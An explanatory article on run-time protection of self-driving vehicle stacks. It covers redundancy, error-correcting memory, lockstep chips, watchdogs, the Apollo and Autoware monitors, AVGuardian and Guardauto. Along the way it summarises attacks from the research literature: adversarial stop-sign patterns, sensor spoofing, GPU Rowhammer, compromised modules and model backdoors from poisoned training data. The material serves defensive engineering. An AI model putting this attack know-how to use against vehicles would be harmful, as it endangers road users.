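# Run-time protection of self-driving systems against internal faults and malicious inputs

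## How a self-driving system works and how faults differ from attacks

A self-driving system combines sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Its driving stack is the chain of software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Parts of the stack can develop internal faults, such as a memory cell flipping from 0 to 1, a program crashing or a message arriving garbled. People can also deceive the stack with malicious inputs, such as a counterfeit satellite signal or an altered road sign. Run-time protection detects and responds to both kinds of problem while the vehicle is driving. Much of it grew out of the engineering of reliable machines, and how well it works against deliberate deception depends on what each check compares.

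The consequences of a failure depend partly on who is driving. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, the software steers, controls speed or does both while a human watches the road. At Level 3, the software drives, but a human must take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 need no human driver, though a Level 4 system works only under limited conditions. Each level describes the feature in use rather than the car. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking is not classified under these levels because it intervenes only for a moment.

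Every vehicle on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention at all times, according to NHTSA, the country's road-safety regulator. Driverless cars operate in taxi fleets. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) puts Waymo's average for the second quarter of 2026 at 3.90 million driverless miles a week, and Tesla's best week at 558,000. In an assisted car, the driver is, at least in principle, a last check on a false reading. A robotaxi has to use its own equipment to detect the problem and, if it cannot continue, bring itself to a safe stop.

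### A stop sign, step by step

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), so the self-driving system has to detect the sign before the car is that close.

A self-driving system first senses its surroundings. Cameras record the scene, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works in rain or fog that obscures a camera's view. A satellite receiver and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, supply data on the car's own motion. The system then works out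 where the car is, usually on a detailed map and precisely enough to tell one lane from the next. This step, called localization, relies on sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate.

Perception finds the objects around the car. A neural network, the detector, picks out a stop sign in each camera frame, and a tracker links those detections into one lasting object. If the detector misses the sign for a few frames, the tracker keeps the object on its list for a while, which matters a great deal for security. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds, such as whether a cyclist is about to cross. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Autoware's *Stop Line*, which documents one planning module of an open-source driving stack, describes how the car should stop just before the line at a stop sign, wait for a set time, and then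 move off. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the vehicle network carries these as messages to the small computers that operate the brakes and steering.

An attack that works on one self-driving system may not affect another, because systems can detect stop signs with cameras, look them up on a map, or do both. Autoware's stop line module uses only lines that the map links to a stop sign. Paint on the physical sign could not affect that module, but a false position might shift the car relative to the mapped line. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, from the Model Y owner's manual, describes a function that uses the forward-facing cameras together with GPS data. According to an older Tesla manual, the function relies heavily on the cameras because maps omit some signs. Waymo uses its map as one of several inputs and relies on live sensing to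 detect temporary stop signs.

### End-to-end models

Some developers have replaced much of this chain with an end-to-end model, a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, reported that industry still used separate modules and kept end-to-end designs for demonstrations. That has since changed, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds close similarities between the systems that Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve describe. End-to-end models are attractive because, in a modular system, errors accumulate from one module to the next and the modules are trained towards inconsistent objectives, as *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) explains. Their drawback is opacity, which *Vision-Language-Action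 Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises in models that go straight from images to actions.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one part fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to generate trajectories. Waymo trains all these parts together, as in an end-to-end model, but the system still produces explicit representations of objects and road features, and a separate layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

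Explicit objects matter for protection because they give a modular stack many places to insert a check. Software can compare the detected sign with the map, or the planned speed with the distance to the line. A pure end-to-end model exposes only raw sensor data as input and a trajectory as output. This argument follows from the architecture, although Waymo, which makes it, has a commercial interest in criticising its rivals' purer designs.

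### Four causes of one failure

The car could drive through the stop sign for four quite different reasons. Writing a module as a function helps distinguish them. The module takes an input *x* and should return *y = f(x)*, where *f* is the computation its designers intended.

- **A random hardware fault.** A stray particle or an ageing component flips a bit, and the module returns something other than *f(x)*. The same program on a healthy computer would have returned the right value.
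- **A software defect.** The program does not compute *f* at all in some circumstances, perhaps because a programmer confused two units. Every copy of the program makes the same mistake.
- **A situation that the design handles badly.** The program computes *f* exactly and nothing has broken, but *f* gives a poor answer here. A detector that misses signs in low sun is an example.
- **An attack.** Someone replaces *x* with a false input *x'*, or replaces *f* itself.

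Safety standards cover the unintended causes and security standards cover the deliberate one, and engineers have often worked on safety and security separately. All four causes can look identical to someone watching the vehicle from the roadside.

Attacks also differ in where they enter. Some come through the physical world, where an attacker can change what the sensors measure without touching the car. One method is an adversarial pattern, a visible pattern computed to make a recognition model give a wrong answer. Another is spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a receiver or sensor accepts as real, such as a false satellite signal or laser pulses that add points to a lidar's picture. Other attacks come through the vehicle's networks, where an intruder can alter the messages that pass between modules. Shen and colleagues also point to two outside connections, the channel that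 updates the map and the one remote operators use to take control, but found no study of either among the attacks they collected. The remaining route is the supply of software and models. An attacker who can tamper with training data may plant a backdoor, so that a model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this poisoning, as opposed to evasion, in which the attacker changes only the model's input.

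Researchers have studied these routes unevenly. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 63.0 percent of the attacks altered the road environment, 27.8 percent acted on a sensor directly and 11.1 percent needed access to the car's software or its development (some attacks combined routes). These shares reflect what researchers chose to study, not which attacks criminals would find easiest.

### Why two computers can agree on a wrong answer

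A check for internal errors tests whether a module computed its output *y* = *f(x)* correctly and whether *y* reached the next module unchanged. If an attacker has replaced the input *x* with *x'*, the module computes *f(x')* correctly and delivers it unchanged, so the check detects no error.

Redundancy, the use of duplicate or alternative parts, shows how faults differ from attacks. Suppose two computers each calculate how hard a car must brake when it is travelling at 12 metres per second and the stop line is 24 metres away. The required deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance, or 144 / 48 = 3 metres per second squared. In binary, 24 is 011000. If a fault flips the first digit in computer A, the stored value becomes 111000, which is 56, and A calculates 144 / 112, or about 1.3, while computer B still calculates 3. If an attacker instead makes the sensors report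 56 metres to both computers, both calculate 1.3.

| Case | Distance in A | Distance in B | Braking from A | Braking from B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 24 m | 24 m | 3.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | Match |
| Flipped bit in A | 56 m | 24 m | 1.3 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | Mismatch |
| False distance to both | 56 m | 56 m | 1.3 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² | Match |

The wrong number is the same in both cases. The comparison catches the flipped bit at once but passes the false distance, so the car crosses the real stop line at about 9 metres per second, or 20 mph. Agreement between the two computers is evidence that both did the same calculation on the same data, but not that the data were true. Engineers call this general problem common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail for the same reason. Identical copies of a defective program or a backdoored model also agree with each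 other.

To detect the false distance, the system needs a second source that the attacker has not also falsified. If computer B took its distance from the map while A used a camera, the two results would differ. A plausibility check, which tests whether a value lies in a believable range or fits with other values, might also help, but only against a careless attacker. On a city street, a distance of 5,000 metres to the next stop line is suspicious, but 56 metres is plausible. Independence is also hard to achieve, even between separate layers. Waymo's trajectory check is a separate layer, but the model's decoder also produces signals for that check, so a false object could in principle influence both the trajectory and some of the evidence used to check it.

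The same argument applies to every module, because each module's output is the next module's input. Once a false sign has passed through perception, the planning module receives it as an ordinary object in an ordinary message.

Some attacks have the same symptoms as faults, so the system can detect them in the same way. An input may crash a program, exhaust its memory or make it miss a deadline, and a timer that checks for output every tenth of a second will detect a missing output whatever the cause. SlowTrack, one of the attacks catalogued by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, fills the camera's view with fake objects so that detection and tracking take longer. It led to vehicle crashes in 95 percent of attempts. A timer can detect this kind of delay, though not a well-made false distance reading. Detecting the delay prevents a crash only if the car responds in time. Restarting the program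 can clear a passing fault but achieves little if the malicious input is still there afterward. A safe stop may be what the attacker wanted, since Shen and colleagues list stranding a vehicle in traffic among the goals of existing attacks.

### From component error to system-level effect

An error in one module can disappear before it has a system-level effect, which is a change in what the whole vehicle does. Fooling a component therefore does not always make the car dangerous.

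Wang and colleagues tested published patterns designed to hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed full-size printed signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance, and then removed detections in a driving simulator to match those rates. Across five pairings of attack and detector, the reported success rates against the detector ranged from 5.2 to 71.2 percent, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

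The way the success rates were calculated is part of the explanation. The 71.2 percent is the average share of missed frames over nine distance ranges, several of which were too far away for that detector to find even an unaltered sign. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66.4 percent. The patterns had much less effect close to the car, where braking has to begin. Under one attack with an overall success rate of 53.1 percent, the sign was still detected in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

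A tracker can keep an object through short runs of missed detections. If it drops an object after ten consecutive misses, and an attack hides the sign in 70 percent of frames, independently each time, the chance that any given ten frames are all misses is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Real misses probably come in runs, since a fixed pattern looks much the same from one frame to the next, so the random-deletion experiment may understate the danger. But Shen and colleagues got nearly the same result when they placed altered signs directly in the simulated scene and had the detector process the images itself. They tried three attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. Two never made the car run the sign. The third hid the sign in more than 90 percent of frames within 10 metres but succeeded only at 10 mph, when the car approached slowly enough for the tracker to drop the sign.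 Both experiments used research stacks, and a production system, one sold to customers or in commercial service, may have a tracker with quite different settings.

Only 25.4 percent of the evaluations in the survey by Shen and colleagues examined the behaviour of the whole vehicle. For attacks on camera object detection, the share was 7.4 percent. A high success rate against a detector is therefore weak evidence that an attack is dangerous.

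This offers little reassurance. A tracker can bridge a gap of a few frames whether a fault or an attacker caused it, but an attacker, unlike a fault, can choose when to cause one. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to account for braking distance and the rest of the driving system, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percent.

Later modules can also enlarge an error. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks through modular stacks, gives the example of a ghost vehicle created by false lidar points. The ghost has to appear very near the car to cause hard braking directly, and placing one within 5 metres of a modern lidar is difficult. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to create. The tracker treats it as a lasting object, the prediction module extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes hard to avoid a collision.

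## Computing hardware: memory codes and duplicated processors

A driving computer stores every number it uses, from camera pixels to steering angles, as bits, which are electrical states that stand for 0 or 1. A cosmic ray or a hot spot on the chip can flip a bit without damaging the circuit. Main memory can also lose data because its cells leak charge. The graphics memory studied in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has to refresh every row of cells within 32 milliseconds to keep its contents.

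The harm depends on which bit flips. Suppose the software stores a steering angle of 2 degrees as a standard 32-bit floating-point number. A flip in the last bit changes the angle by less than a millionth of a degree, but a flip in the sign bit changes it to −2 degrees, and a flip in one of the exponent bits changes it to 32 degrees. The wrong number reaches the wheels only if the program reads it before overwriting it and no later module smooths it out or discards it.

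### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits beside the data. A common layout puts 64 data bits and 8 check bits into a 72-bit word. In a textbook version, 71 of the bits are numbered 1 to 71, with seven check bits at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Each of the seven covers one group of positions. The check bit at position 4, for example, covers every position whose number includes a 4 when written as a sum of powers of two, such as 5 (4 + 1) and 12 (8 + 4). When the computer writes the word, it sets each of these check bits so that its group contains an even number of 1s. It sets the eighth check bit so that the whole word also contains an even number of 1s.

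When the computer reads the word back, the memory controller counts again and adds up the numbers of the groups that have become odd.

| Flipped bits | Odd groups | Sum | Whole word | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 32, 4, 1 | 37 | Odd | Flips bit 37 back |
| 37 and 12 | 32, 8, 1 | 41 | Even | Reports an error it cannot correct |
| 37, 12 and 6 | 32, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 47 | Odd | Flips bit 47, which was correct |

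With one flip, the sum is the position of the damaged bit. Two flips leave the parity of the whole word even, which one flip cannot do, so the controller can detect that the sum does not locate the error. Three flips can look like one flip somewhere else. When they do, the controller flips a correct bit, and the program receives a word with four wrong bits and no warning. Some triples are detectable because their sum is above 71. Engineers call this kind of code SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection.

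The code protects data only while they are in memory. If an arithmetic circuit produces a wrong result, the memory stores it with valid check bits.

### Lockstep and Tesla's two-chip computer

To detect arithmetic errors, lockstep processors run the same instructions on the same data in two cores, and a circuit compares the cores' outputs at every step. Designers often run one core a few clock cycles behind the other, so that a single electrical disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. A mismatch doesn't show which core is right, so the system has to restart the calculation or hand over to a backup. Lockstep also needs twice the silicon, which makes it expensive for the large processors that run neural networks.

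Tesla's 2019 driving computer applies the same idea to whole chips. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, the board carries two identical chips, each with its own power supply, memory, storage and operating system. Each supply powers half the cameras, but both chips receive all the video. Each chip plans what the car should do next, and a small lockstep processor checks that the two plans match before the car acts. The memory controller supports error correction, but Tesla may not use it.

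*Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (Cutress, 2019) reports that when Tesla presented the design at the Hot Chips conference, someone asked what happens if the chips disagree. The speaker replied that the frame rate is high and a dropped frame does not affect performance. That answer is reasonable for a passing fault, but it does not explain what the car does if the disagreement continues. The speaker also said that the software team could use the second chip either for redundancy or to share the work, although Tesla had designed it mainly for safety. Tesla seems to have activated redundancy after cars with the new computer began shipping in March 2019. Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3's Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* reports that the hacker greentheonly found the function active in an update later that year.

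New Teslas carry a successor called AI4, which also has two chips. Tesla says the chips run the same tasks, check each other's results and take over at once after a fault, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*. Elon Musk's more recent remarks suggest that the chips' workloads differ. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars* reports that Reality View, a live picture of the car's surroundings, runs on the second chip and uses half of one of its three neural-network accelerators. The driving software could still be duplicated, but Tesla has not said publicly how much computing power it keeps for redundancy, or whether one chip could bring the car to a safe stop if the other failed.

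A third chip would allow a majority vote. Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026) reported that greentheonly's reading of the firmware suggested a three-chip design. This was unconfirmed, and Tesla could equally use a third chip for extra computing power. Musk said in November 2026 that the next generation, AI5, would go to Tesla's Optimus robot and that cars would stay on AI4, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026).

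### Which hardware faults become dangerous

Researchers measure the effect of hardware faults by causing them on purpose, usually in simulation. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with two complete driving stacks, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They assumed that error-correcting codes already protected the memory, and studied the faults that could still occur in the graphics processor (GPU), which runs the neural networks.

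In 2,400 simulated drives with DriveAV, researchers flipped one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen GPU instruction. In 1.9 percent of cases, the steering, throttle or brake command changed without any alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. Another 7.35 percent of the faults crashed or froze the software. None of these faults brought the car within a metre of an obstacle ahead or more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. The software recalculates everything many times a second, so a wrong value usually disappears before the car has moved far. The filters that combine sensor readings and smooth the commands reduce the effect of any error that remains. This also supports Tesla's relaxed view of a single dropped frame.

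But random testing is a poor way to find rare disasters, so Jha and colleagues defined a safety margin, δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault matters if it reduces δ from positive to zero or below. In one example, another car cut in on a motorway and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault that raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash that full braking could not prevent.

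To find such moments, the researchers built a statistical model of how errors spread through Apollo. Each of three driving scenarios had 98,400 possible faults, and simulating all of them for one scenario would have taken 615 days. They used the model to identify 561 critical faults across the three scenarios, about 0.2 percent of the candidates, in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of these led to a hazard, nearly always a collision with a pedestrian. The faults were harsher than typical bit flips because the researchers wrote extreme or badly wrong values straight into the outputs of software modules. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a badly timed error can do than of how often hardware produces one.

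Since most errors fade on their own, it may be enough to protect the few places where they do not. In *BRAUM*, Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (2022) looked for those places in Autoware, an open-source self-driving software stack. Over 30 days they injected 14,196 errors into 23 modules. The errors included flipped processor bits and imitations of software bugs and adversarial attacks. They recorded how often each module's errors reached the final driving commands, then added protection to four modules.

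| Autoware module | Errors reaching the commands | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Last gate before the commands leave | 80.6% | 8.3% |
| Filter that smooths the commands | 69.2% | 8.8% |
| Speed setting | 36.3% | 7.6% |
| Lidar object detection | 0% | 0% |

The protection compares a module's output with its average over the last ten frames. If the output is too many standard deviations from that average, the computer runs the module again. The protection also replaces outlying inputs with more typical ones. It skips modules such as the lidar detector because later stages remove their errors. Across the stack, this cut the rate at which errors spread by 90.1 percent without additional hardware.

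The protection software itself caused 97.3 percent of the remaining failures at the last gate, by replacing a genuine sudden change in the input with a recent average. An emergency stop is also a genuine sudden change, so a check like this could delay one.

The zeros are also less reassuring than they look. Gan and colleagues imitated attacks by changing or deleting objects that the camera software had detected. None of these errors reached the commands, but the lidar still detected the real obstacles, and Autoware combined its measurements with the camera's results. The criterion was lenient, since an output counted as corrupted only if it lay far outside its normal range. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning a module does not fix software bugs or adversarial attacks.

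### Deliberate bit flips

Rowhammer is a technique for deliberately flipping bits in memory. A program accesses certain rows so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge before their next refresh, and some of their bits flip. The program never writes to the rows it damages, so ordinary access controls do not stop it. Modern memory chips are designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but an attacker can overwhelm this defence by spreading accesses over many rows.

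For a decade, this problem mainly affected the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that it also affects graphics memory. The attack produced eight bit flips across four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card, but none on NVIDIA's A100 or RTX 3080. All eight were isolated, so a SECDED code can correct them, and NVIDIA therefore recommended turning on error correction.

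Later attacks produced far more flips. Lin and colleagues compare the rates per gigabyte on the A6000:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

At GPUThor's rate, several flips begin to land in the same protected block. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips on four models of card. With it on, the A6000 still corrected single flips, but double flips occurred about once an hour, and each one shut down everything running on the GPU until a reset. The shutdown came up to 10 milliseconds after detection, and a program could still use the corrupted data in that time. They also found a triple flip that matched the last row of the memory table above. The controller changed a fourth bit, recorded a successful correction and continued operating. Both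 double and triple flips let them take control of the host computer, although the double-flip attack worked only when a hardware barrier between the GPU and main memory was off.

Error correction therefore stops Rowhammer while bit flips are sparse. As they become denser, it turns some attacks into crashes and misses a few. A sudden rise in corrected errors can also warn of an attack, but the error counter on these cards becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger codes, or memory that counts how often a program opens each row, would give more protection.

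It is unclear how much of this applies to cars. The attacker must first run a program on the GPU, which in a vehicle means having already broken into the driving computer. Lin and colleagues demonstrated the attack on workstation cards, but it failed on the newer cards they tried. Tesla's AI4 uses GDDR6, the same family of memory as the vulnerable cards, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*. This doesn't establish that AI4 is vulnerable, since the RTX 3080 tested in *GPUHammer* also has GDDR6 and showed no bit flips.

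A duplicated computer should help here. The weak cells differ from one memory chip to the next, so flips are unlikely to corrupt both copies identically, and comparing the two processors' plans could expose the damage. If a double flip crashes one processor, the other can take over, provided it has the capacity. An intruder with full control of both processors could still make the same change in each.

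An attacker with physical access can also briefly disturb a chip's voltage or clock, which can make it skip instructions, including safety checks, as Bulusu explains in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Lockstep catches this if the two cores make different errors. Cores that share a clock and a power supply might make the same error, which is one reason for the delay between them and for Tesla's separate power supplies.

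### The same false image in both computers

Sending every camera's video to both chips protects against breakdowns, because if one chip fails, the other still receives video from every camera. But an altered stop sign then misleads both chips, and their plans match, just as the two braking calculations did for the false distance. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because the computer calculates the check bits after the false pixels arrive, so the memory preserves those pixels.

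An altered program that runs on both chips affects them in the same way. Tesla's chip accepts only code with the company's cryptographic signature, which should block software substituted by an intruder. But a signature shows only where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If someone poisoned the model during training, Tesla could sign it without knowing, and both chips would run it.

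Different software on each side would be harder to fool. DriveAV has a separate network that looks for drivable space rather than objects. When Jha and colleagues made obstacles vanish from the object detector's output, this network helped DriveAV stay safe, while Apollo, which had no equivalent, was more vulnerable. But two different programs rarely produce exactly the same answer, so the comparator has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can try to stay within them. Both networks may also depend on the same cameras, in which case a pattern that fools one could fool the other.

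## Software processes: watchdogs, monitors and isolation

A driving stack runs as dozens of separate programs, called processes. Even when the processors work correctly, a process can crash, freeze, fall behind or use up memory that the others need. In Apollo and Autoware, processes exchange data by publish-subscribe messaging. One process publishes messages on a named topic, such as the car's position, and the processes that need them subscribe to it. If the publisher fails, its messages arrive less often or stop, and monitoring software mostly looks for this symptom.

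### Watchdogs, deadlines and restarts

A heartbeat is a message that a process sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reaction, such as a restart, unless the process resets it in time. If a process normally resets a 100-millisecond watchdog every 50 milliseconds and then freezes, the timer runs out 100 milliseconds after the last reset.

CentOS's *Watchdogs*, part of the documentation for an automotive version of Linux, describes some watchdogs that are stricter than a simple timer. A windowed watchdog also rejects resets that come too early, so it can catch a program that runs through its loop too quickly without doing its work. A question-and-answer watchdog gives the program a small calculation and accepts only the correct result. Both kinds catch more failures than a simple timer, but they don't detect false sensor readings.

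Detecting a fault and recovering from it must together take less time than the fault takes to become dangerous. Suppose a car can go 500 milliseconds without a new steering command before it starts to leave its lane. A watchdog that times out after 100 milliseconds leaves 400 milliseconds for recovery. Restarting a small program might fit into that time, but reloading a large neural network probably would not, so the car would need a backup that is already running.

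On Linux, a program called systemd can restart other programs that fail. If the kernel, the core of the operating system, crashes, systemd stops too, but a separate hardware timer can still reset the computer. The CentOS developers configured their kernel to halt on errors after which Linux would normally try to keep running, because they prioritized detecting errors over recovering from them.

A process can also keep running but deliver its results too late. An older design from TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, detects this by monitoring a chain of processes, such as the one that leads from a lidar scan to a braking command. If one run of the chain starts at time *r*, the next should start at *r + p*, where *p* is the normal interval, and finish by *r + p + d*, where *d* is the time allowed. For example, if *p* is 100 milliseconds, *d* is 300 milliseconds and one run starts at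 0, the next should finish by 400 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the monitor reports a missed deadline, which can trigger an emergency response, but it does not interrupt the late code. The time allowed is fixed whatever the car's speed, so TIER IV assumed that engineers would set it for the most demanding conditions in which the car is meant to drive.

### What Apollo and Autoware do when a process fails

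Apollo splits the work between two modules, Monitor and Guardian. According to Apollo's documentation, Monitor checks whether chosen processes are running, whether their topics are updating, how often data arrive, and how much processor time, memory and disk space the system is using. It also checks hardware such as the GPS receiver, and combines the results into one status, from OK to fatal. The documentation lists "data integrity" among the checks, but the topic check it describes tests only whether a topic is updating normally.

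Guardian sits between the control module and the vehicle network. *Guardian 安全守护模块*, a Chinese-language guide to the code, explains that Guardian runs every 10 milliseconds and normally passes on the control module's commands unchanged. It takes over if Monitor reports a safety problem or sends nothing for 2.5 seconds. Guardian then cuts the throttle, straightens the steering and applies the brakes at 25 percent, or at 50 percent if Monitor has requested an emergency stop. Guardian should also brake at 50 percent when the ultrasonic sensors detect a nearby obstacle, but temporary code currently makes it ignore those sensors.

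This fallback is crude because a car at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, and straightening the wheels in a bend could take it out of its lane. Guardian also has no timer for the control module's messages, so it depends on Monitor to detect when they stop. Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues called Guardian's reactions minimal in *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*. They proposed a simple backup controller that would keep driving the car with basic sensors such as radar, but left it for future work.

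Autoware has a more elaborate system, in which a *topic state monitor* reports an error if a topic has never arrived, has become very slow, or has stopped for longer than a set limit (one second by default). A diagnostic graph then shows which functions the error affects. In an example from Autoware's *Diagnostics*, a camera error puts the perception module into an error state, which in turn puts autonomous driving into an error state. Emergency mode remains available because it depends only on the connection to the vehicle. An error that lasts long enough can latch, meaning it stays active until someone resets it, even if the camera recovers.

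Another module chooses how the car stops. Autoware's *Fail-safe* describes a comfortable stop, with gentle braking, and an emergency stop, with maximum braking. The car can switch from the first to the second but not back. Autoware can also pull over to the side of the road, but this function is off by default, so the car would normally stop in its lane. According to Autoware's *mrm_handler*, the module makes an emergency stop if it goes half a second without a report on which driving modes are available. Guardian takes five times as long to react when Monitor's messages stop.

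All these monitors mainly check whether and when messages arrive. Autoware.Auto's *vehicle interface failure analysis*, from an earlier branch of the project, treats late data and false data differently. If data are late, the car comes to a safe stop. The software replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one and ignores a message that is older than the last. For data that are simply wrong, the analysis relies on a check against the vehicle's current state and on unspecified "security features".

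### A compromised module with a healthy heartbeat

An intruder who takes over a process has good reason to keep it running normally. In *AVGuardian*, Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues (2020) studied what such an intruder could do in Apollo with full control of one module. They considered the modules that operate the GPS receiver and lidar especially exposed, because Apollo's developers had already fixed programming errors there, including memory errors of the kind attackers exploit. An attacker may not need to break in. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that a malicious open-source package or a compromised software dependency can affect perception and then spread to planning and control.

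An intruder who takes over an Apollo module gains more access to messages than the module needs. A message can have dozens of fields, and a module with permission to publish it can set every one. Many modules only copy some of these fields from messages they received, but could also change them. A module that subscribes to a message receives every field, including those it never uses. Hong and colleagues analysed the source code of Apollo 5.0 and found 581 cases of excess permission. Modules never used 520 of the 749 fields they received, and only copied 61 of the 203 fields they published.

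Two of these cases led to collisions in simulation. In one, the intruder controlled part of the GPS module. Apollo converts an obstacle's position relative to the car, *x*, into a position in the outside world, *y = Ax + b*, where *A* corrects for the direction the car is facing and *b* is the car's position. The GPS module should copy *b* unchanged from another message, but the intruder added an offset of up to 15 metres in each horizontal direction for about five seconds. This shifted the estimated position of an obstacle by the same amount, so a vehicle directly ahead appeared to be farther away and in another lane, and the self-driving car hit it.

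In the other case, a compromised lidar module changed a field for the size of the lidar's picture. The perception module then treated the picture as empty and detected no obstacles. Baidu's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid, assuming an intruder had already taken over the module. They said they had kept the message format permissive to encourage outside contributions.

A heartbeat would not reveal either attack. The compromised process is still running, its messages arrive on time and it uses a normal amount of memory. The heartbeat only confirms that something in the process can still send messages, and an intruder who controls the process can send them too.

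AVGuardian protects each message field separately. Before a message reaches a subscriber, the software blanks any field that the subscriber doesn't use. If a module is supposed to copy a field unchanged, the module that first produced the value adds a digital signature, which others can verify but cannot forge without the signer's secret key. The copying module passes on both the value and the signature. If it changes the value, the signature no longer matches, and the receiving module requests the original value directly from its source.

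An intruder could instead save an old value with its valid signature and send it again later. The signature therefore includes the time, and the receiver rejects values that are too old. In the GPS attack, the intruder would have had to reuse a message at least four seconds old to shift an obstacle out of the lane. Genuine messages arrived within 110 milliseconds, so the two were easy to tell apart. Hong and colleagues also tested a much harder case, in which the intruder reused the immediately preceding message. Limits that correctly classified 99 percent of either the genuine or the repeated messages misclassified less than 6 percent of the other group.

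The protection increased the average delay from a position message to a control command from 110 to 118 milliseconds, with a worst case of 138. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 11 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds. Signing accounted for 72 percent of the added delay, and special hardware could make signing faster.

The defence works only for values that a module should not change. The planning module has to write a new trajectory, so a compromised planner can write a dangerous one, and AVGuardian has no original to compare it with. A signature doesn't help against a false satellite position either, because the module that first receives the position signs it as genuine. AVGuardian also does not cover an intruder withholding messages, although an ordinary timeout should catch that.

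### Guardauto

*Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is probably the most complete published attempt to protect a whole driving stack at run time from both breakdowns and intruders. It divides Autoware into eight components: data loading, localization, sensing, fusion, object tracking, path planning, motion planning and path following. Each runs in its own partition, so a crash or malware in one does not easily spread to the others. The four components more exposed to outside devices run in virtual machines, which imitate complete computers with their own operating systems. The other four run in containers, which are faster but share a kernel.

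In Guardauto, a separate guard watches each component in three ways. It compares processor and memory use with preset limits and recent values. It also checks the list of running processes. The same programs should run throughout a drive, so an unfamiliar process could be malware, and a change in a known process's ID number or memory location is also suspicious. Finally, the guard records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. Cheng and colleagues trained a statistical model on the system calls of a clean system, and the guard raises an alarm if the pattern of calls differs from the model. The guard for the component that sends driving commands also looks for forged messages on the vehicle network.

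If a guard finds a problem, it restarts the component or starts a backup. The prototype allows only one restart or one backup per component. This limit matters more for attacks than for random crashes, because an intruder can probably break into an identical backup in the same way.

#### Finding the source of a cascade

When one component fails, the components that depend on it may also appear to fail. If fusion sends corrupted data, object tracking might crash even though its own code is sound. Restarting object tracking would not help while the corrupted data kept arriving.

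The guards therefore exchange messages about their components' health. When a guard detects a failure, it first queries the upstream guards, whose components supply data to its own. If any of them reports a failure, it waits. Once all upstream components are healthy, it checks its own component again and repairs it only if the problem remains. In this example, the object-tracking guard waits while the fusion guard finds that its upstream components are healthy and starts a backup. If object tracking then works normally again, its guard does nothing.

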